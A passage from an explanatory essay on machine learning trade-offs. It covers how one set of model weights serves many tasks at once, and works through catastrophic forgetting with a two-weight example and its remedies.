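This trade-off probably limits people more than computers. A brain uses the same tissue to store what it has learned and to carry out the current task, and a person cannot run a second copy of it. A computer can use one set of weights for many tasks and keep a separate record of the work in progress for each. This is how a chatbot answers a hundred users in one batch without mixing up their conversations. Each extra task uses more memory and computation but requires no further training. Difficulties return when the tasks depend on each other, because the separate runs then have to exchange information. All of this also applies to models that mix recurrent and attention layers.

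### New learning that overwrites the old

Networks that learn one thing after another can lose the first, a problem that researchers call catastrophic forgetting. It can happen in a network with only two weights, w₁ and w₂, whose output is

w₁x₁ + w₂x₂.

Suppose the network has learned to output 2 for the input (1, 1), with both weights at 1. It then trains on a new example, in which the input (1, 0) should produce 3. The second input is zero, so training changes only the first weight, which rises to 3. The network now gets the new example right but outputs 4 for the old one.

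The network could fit both examples, since weights of 3 and −1 satisfy them exactly. It forgot the old one because it was then trained only on the new one. If training alternates between the two examples, the weights move closer to 3 and −1 each time. Developers do this on a large scale when they mix old material into new training data. They can also keep the old weights fixed and add new ones for the new task.

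Some forgetting is unavoidable once a memory is full. A simple counting argument shows that a model whose weights take up 14 gigabytes cannot store more than 14 gigabytes of unrelated facts. But most forgetting of the kind in the example happens long before that point, and no theorem shows that it is necessary. Brains show that a finite system can keep learning for decades, although people also forget a great deal.

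Hybrids help very little with this trade-off. Their recurrent layers can overwrite details within one conversation, and their attention layers can preserve those details until the conversation ends. But neither kind changes the model's weights, so neither lets the model build up skill over years of work. This is the trade-off that corresponds to people's remaining lead in lifelong learning. Developers can, however, keep the old version of a model and use it for tasks the new version has forgotten, which people can't do with their own brains.
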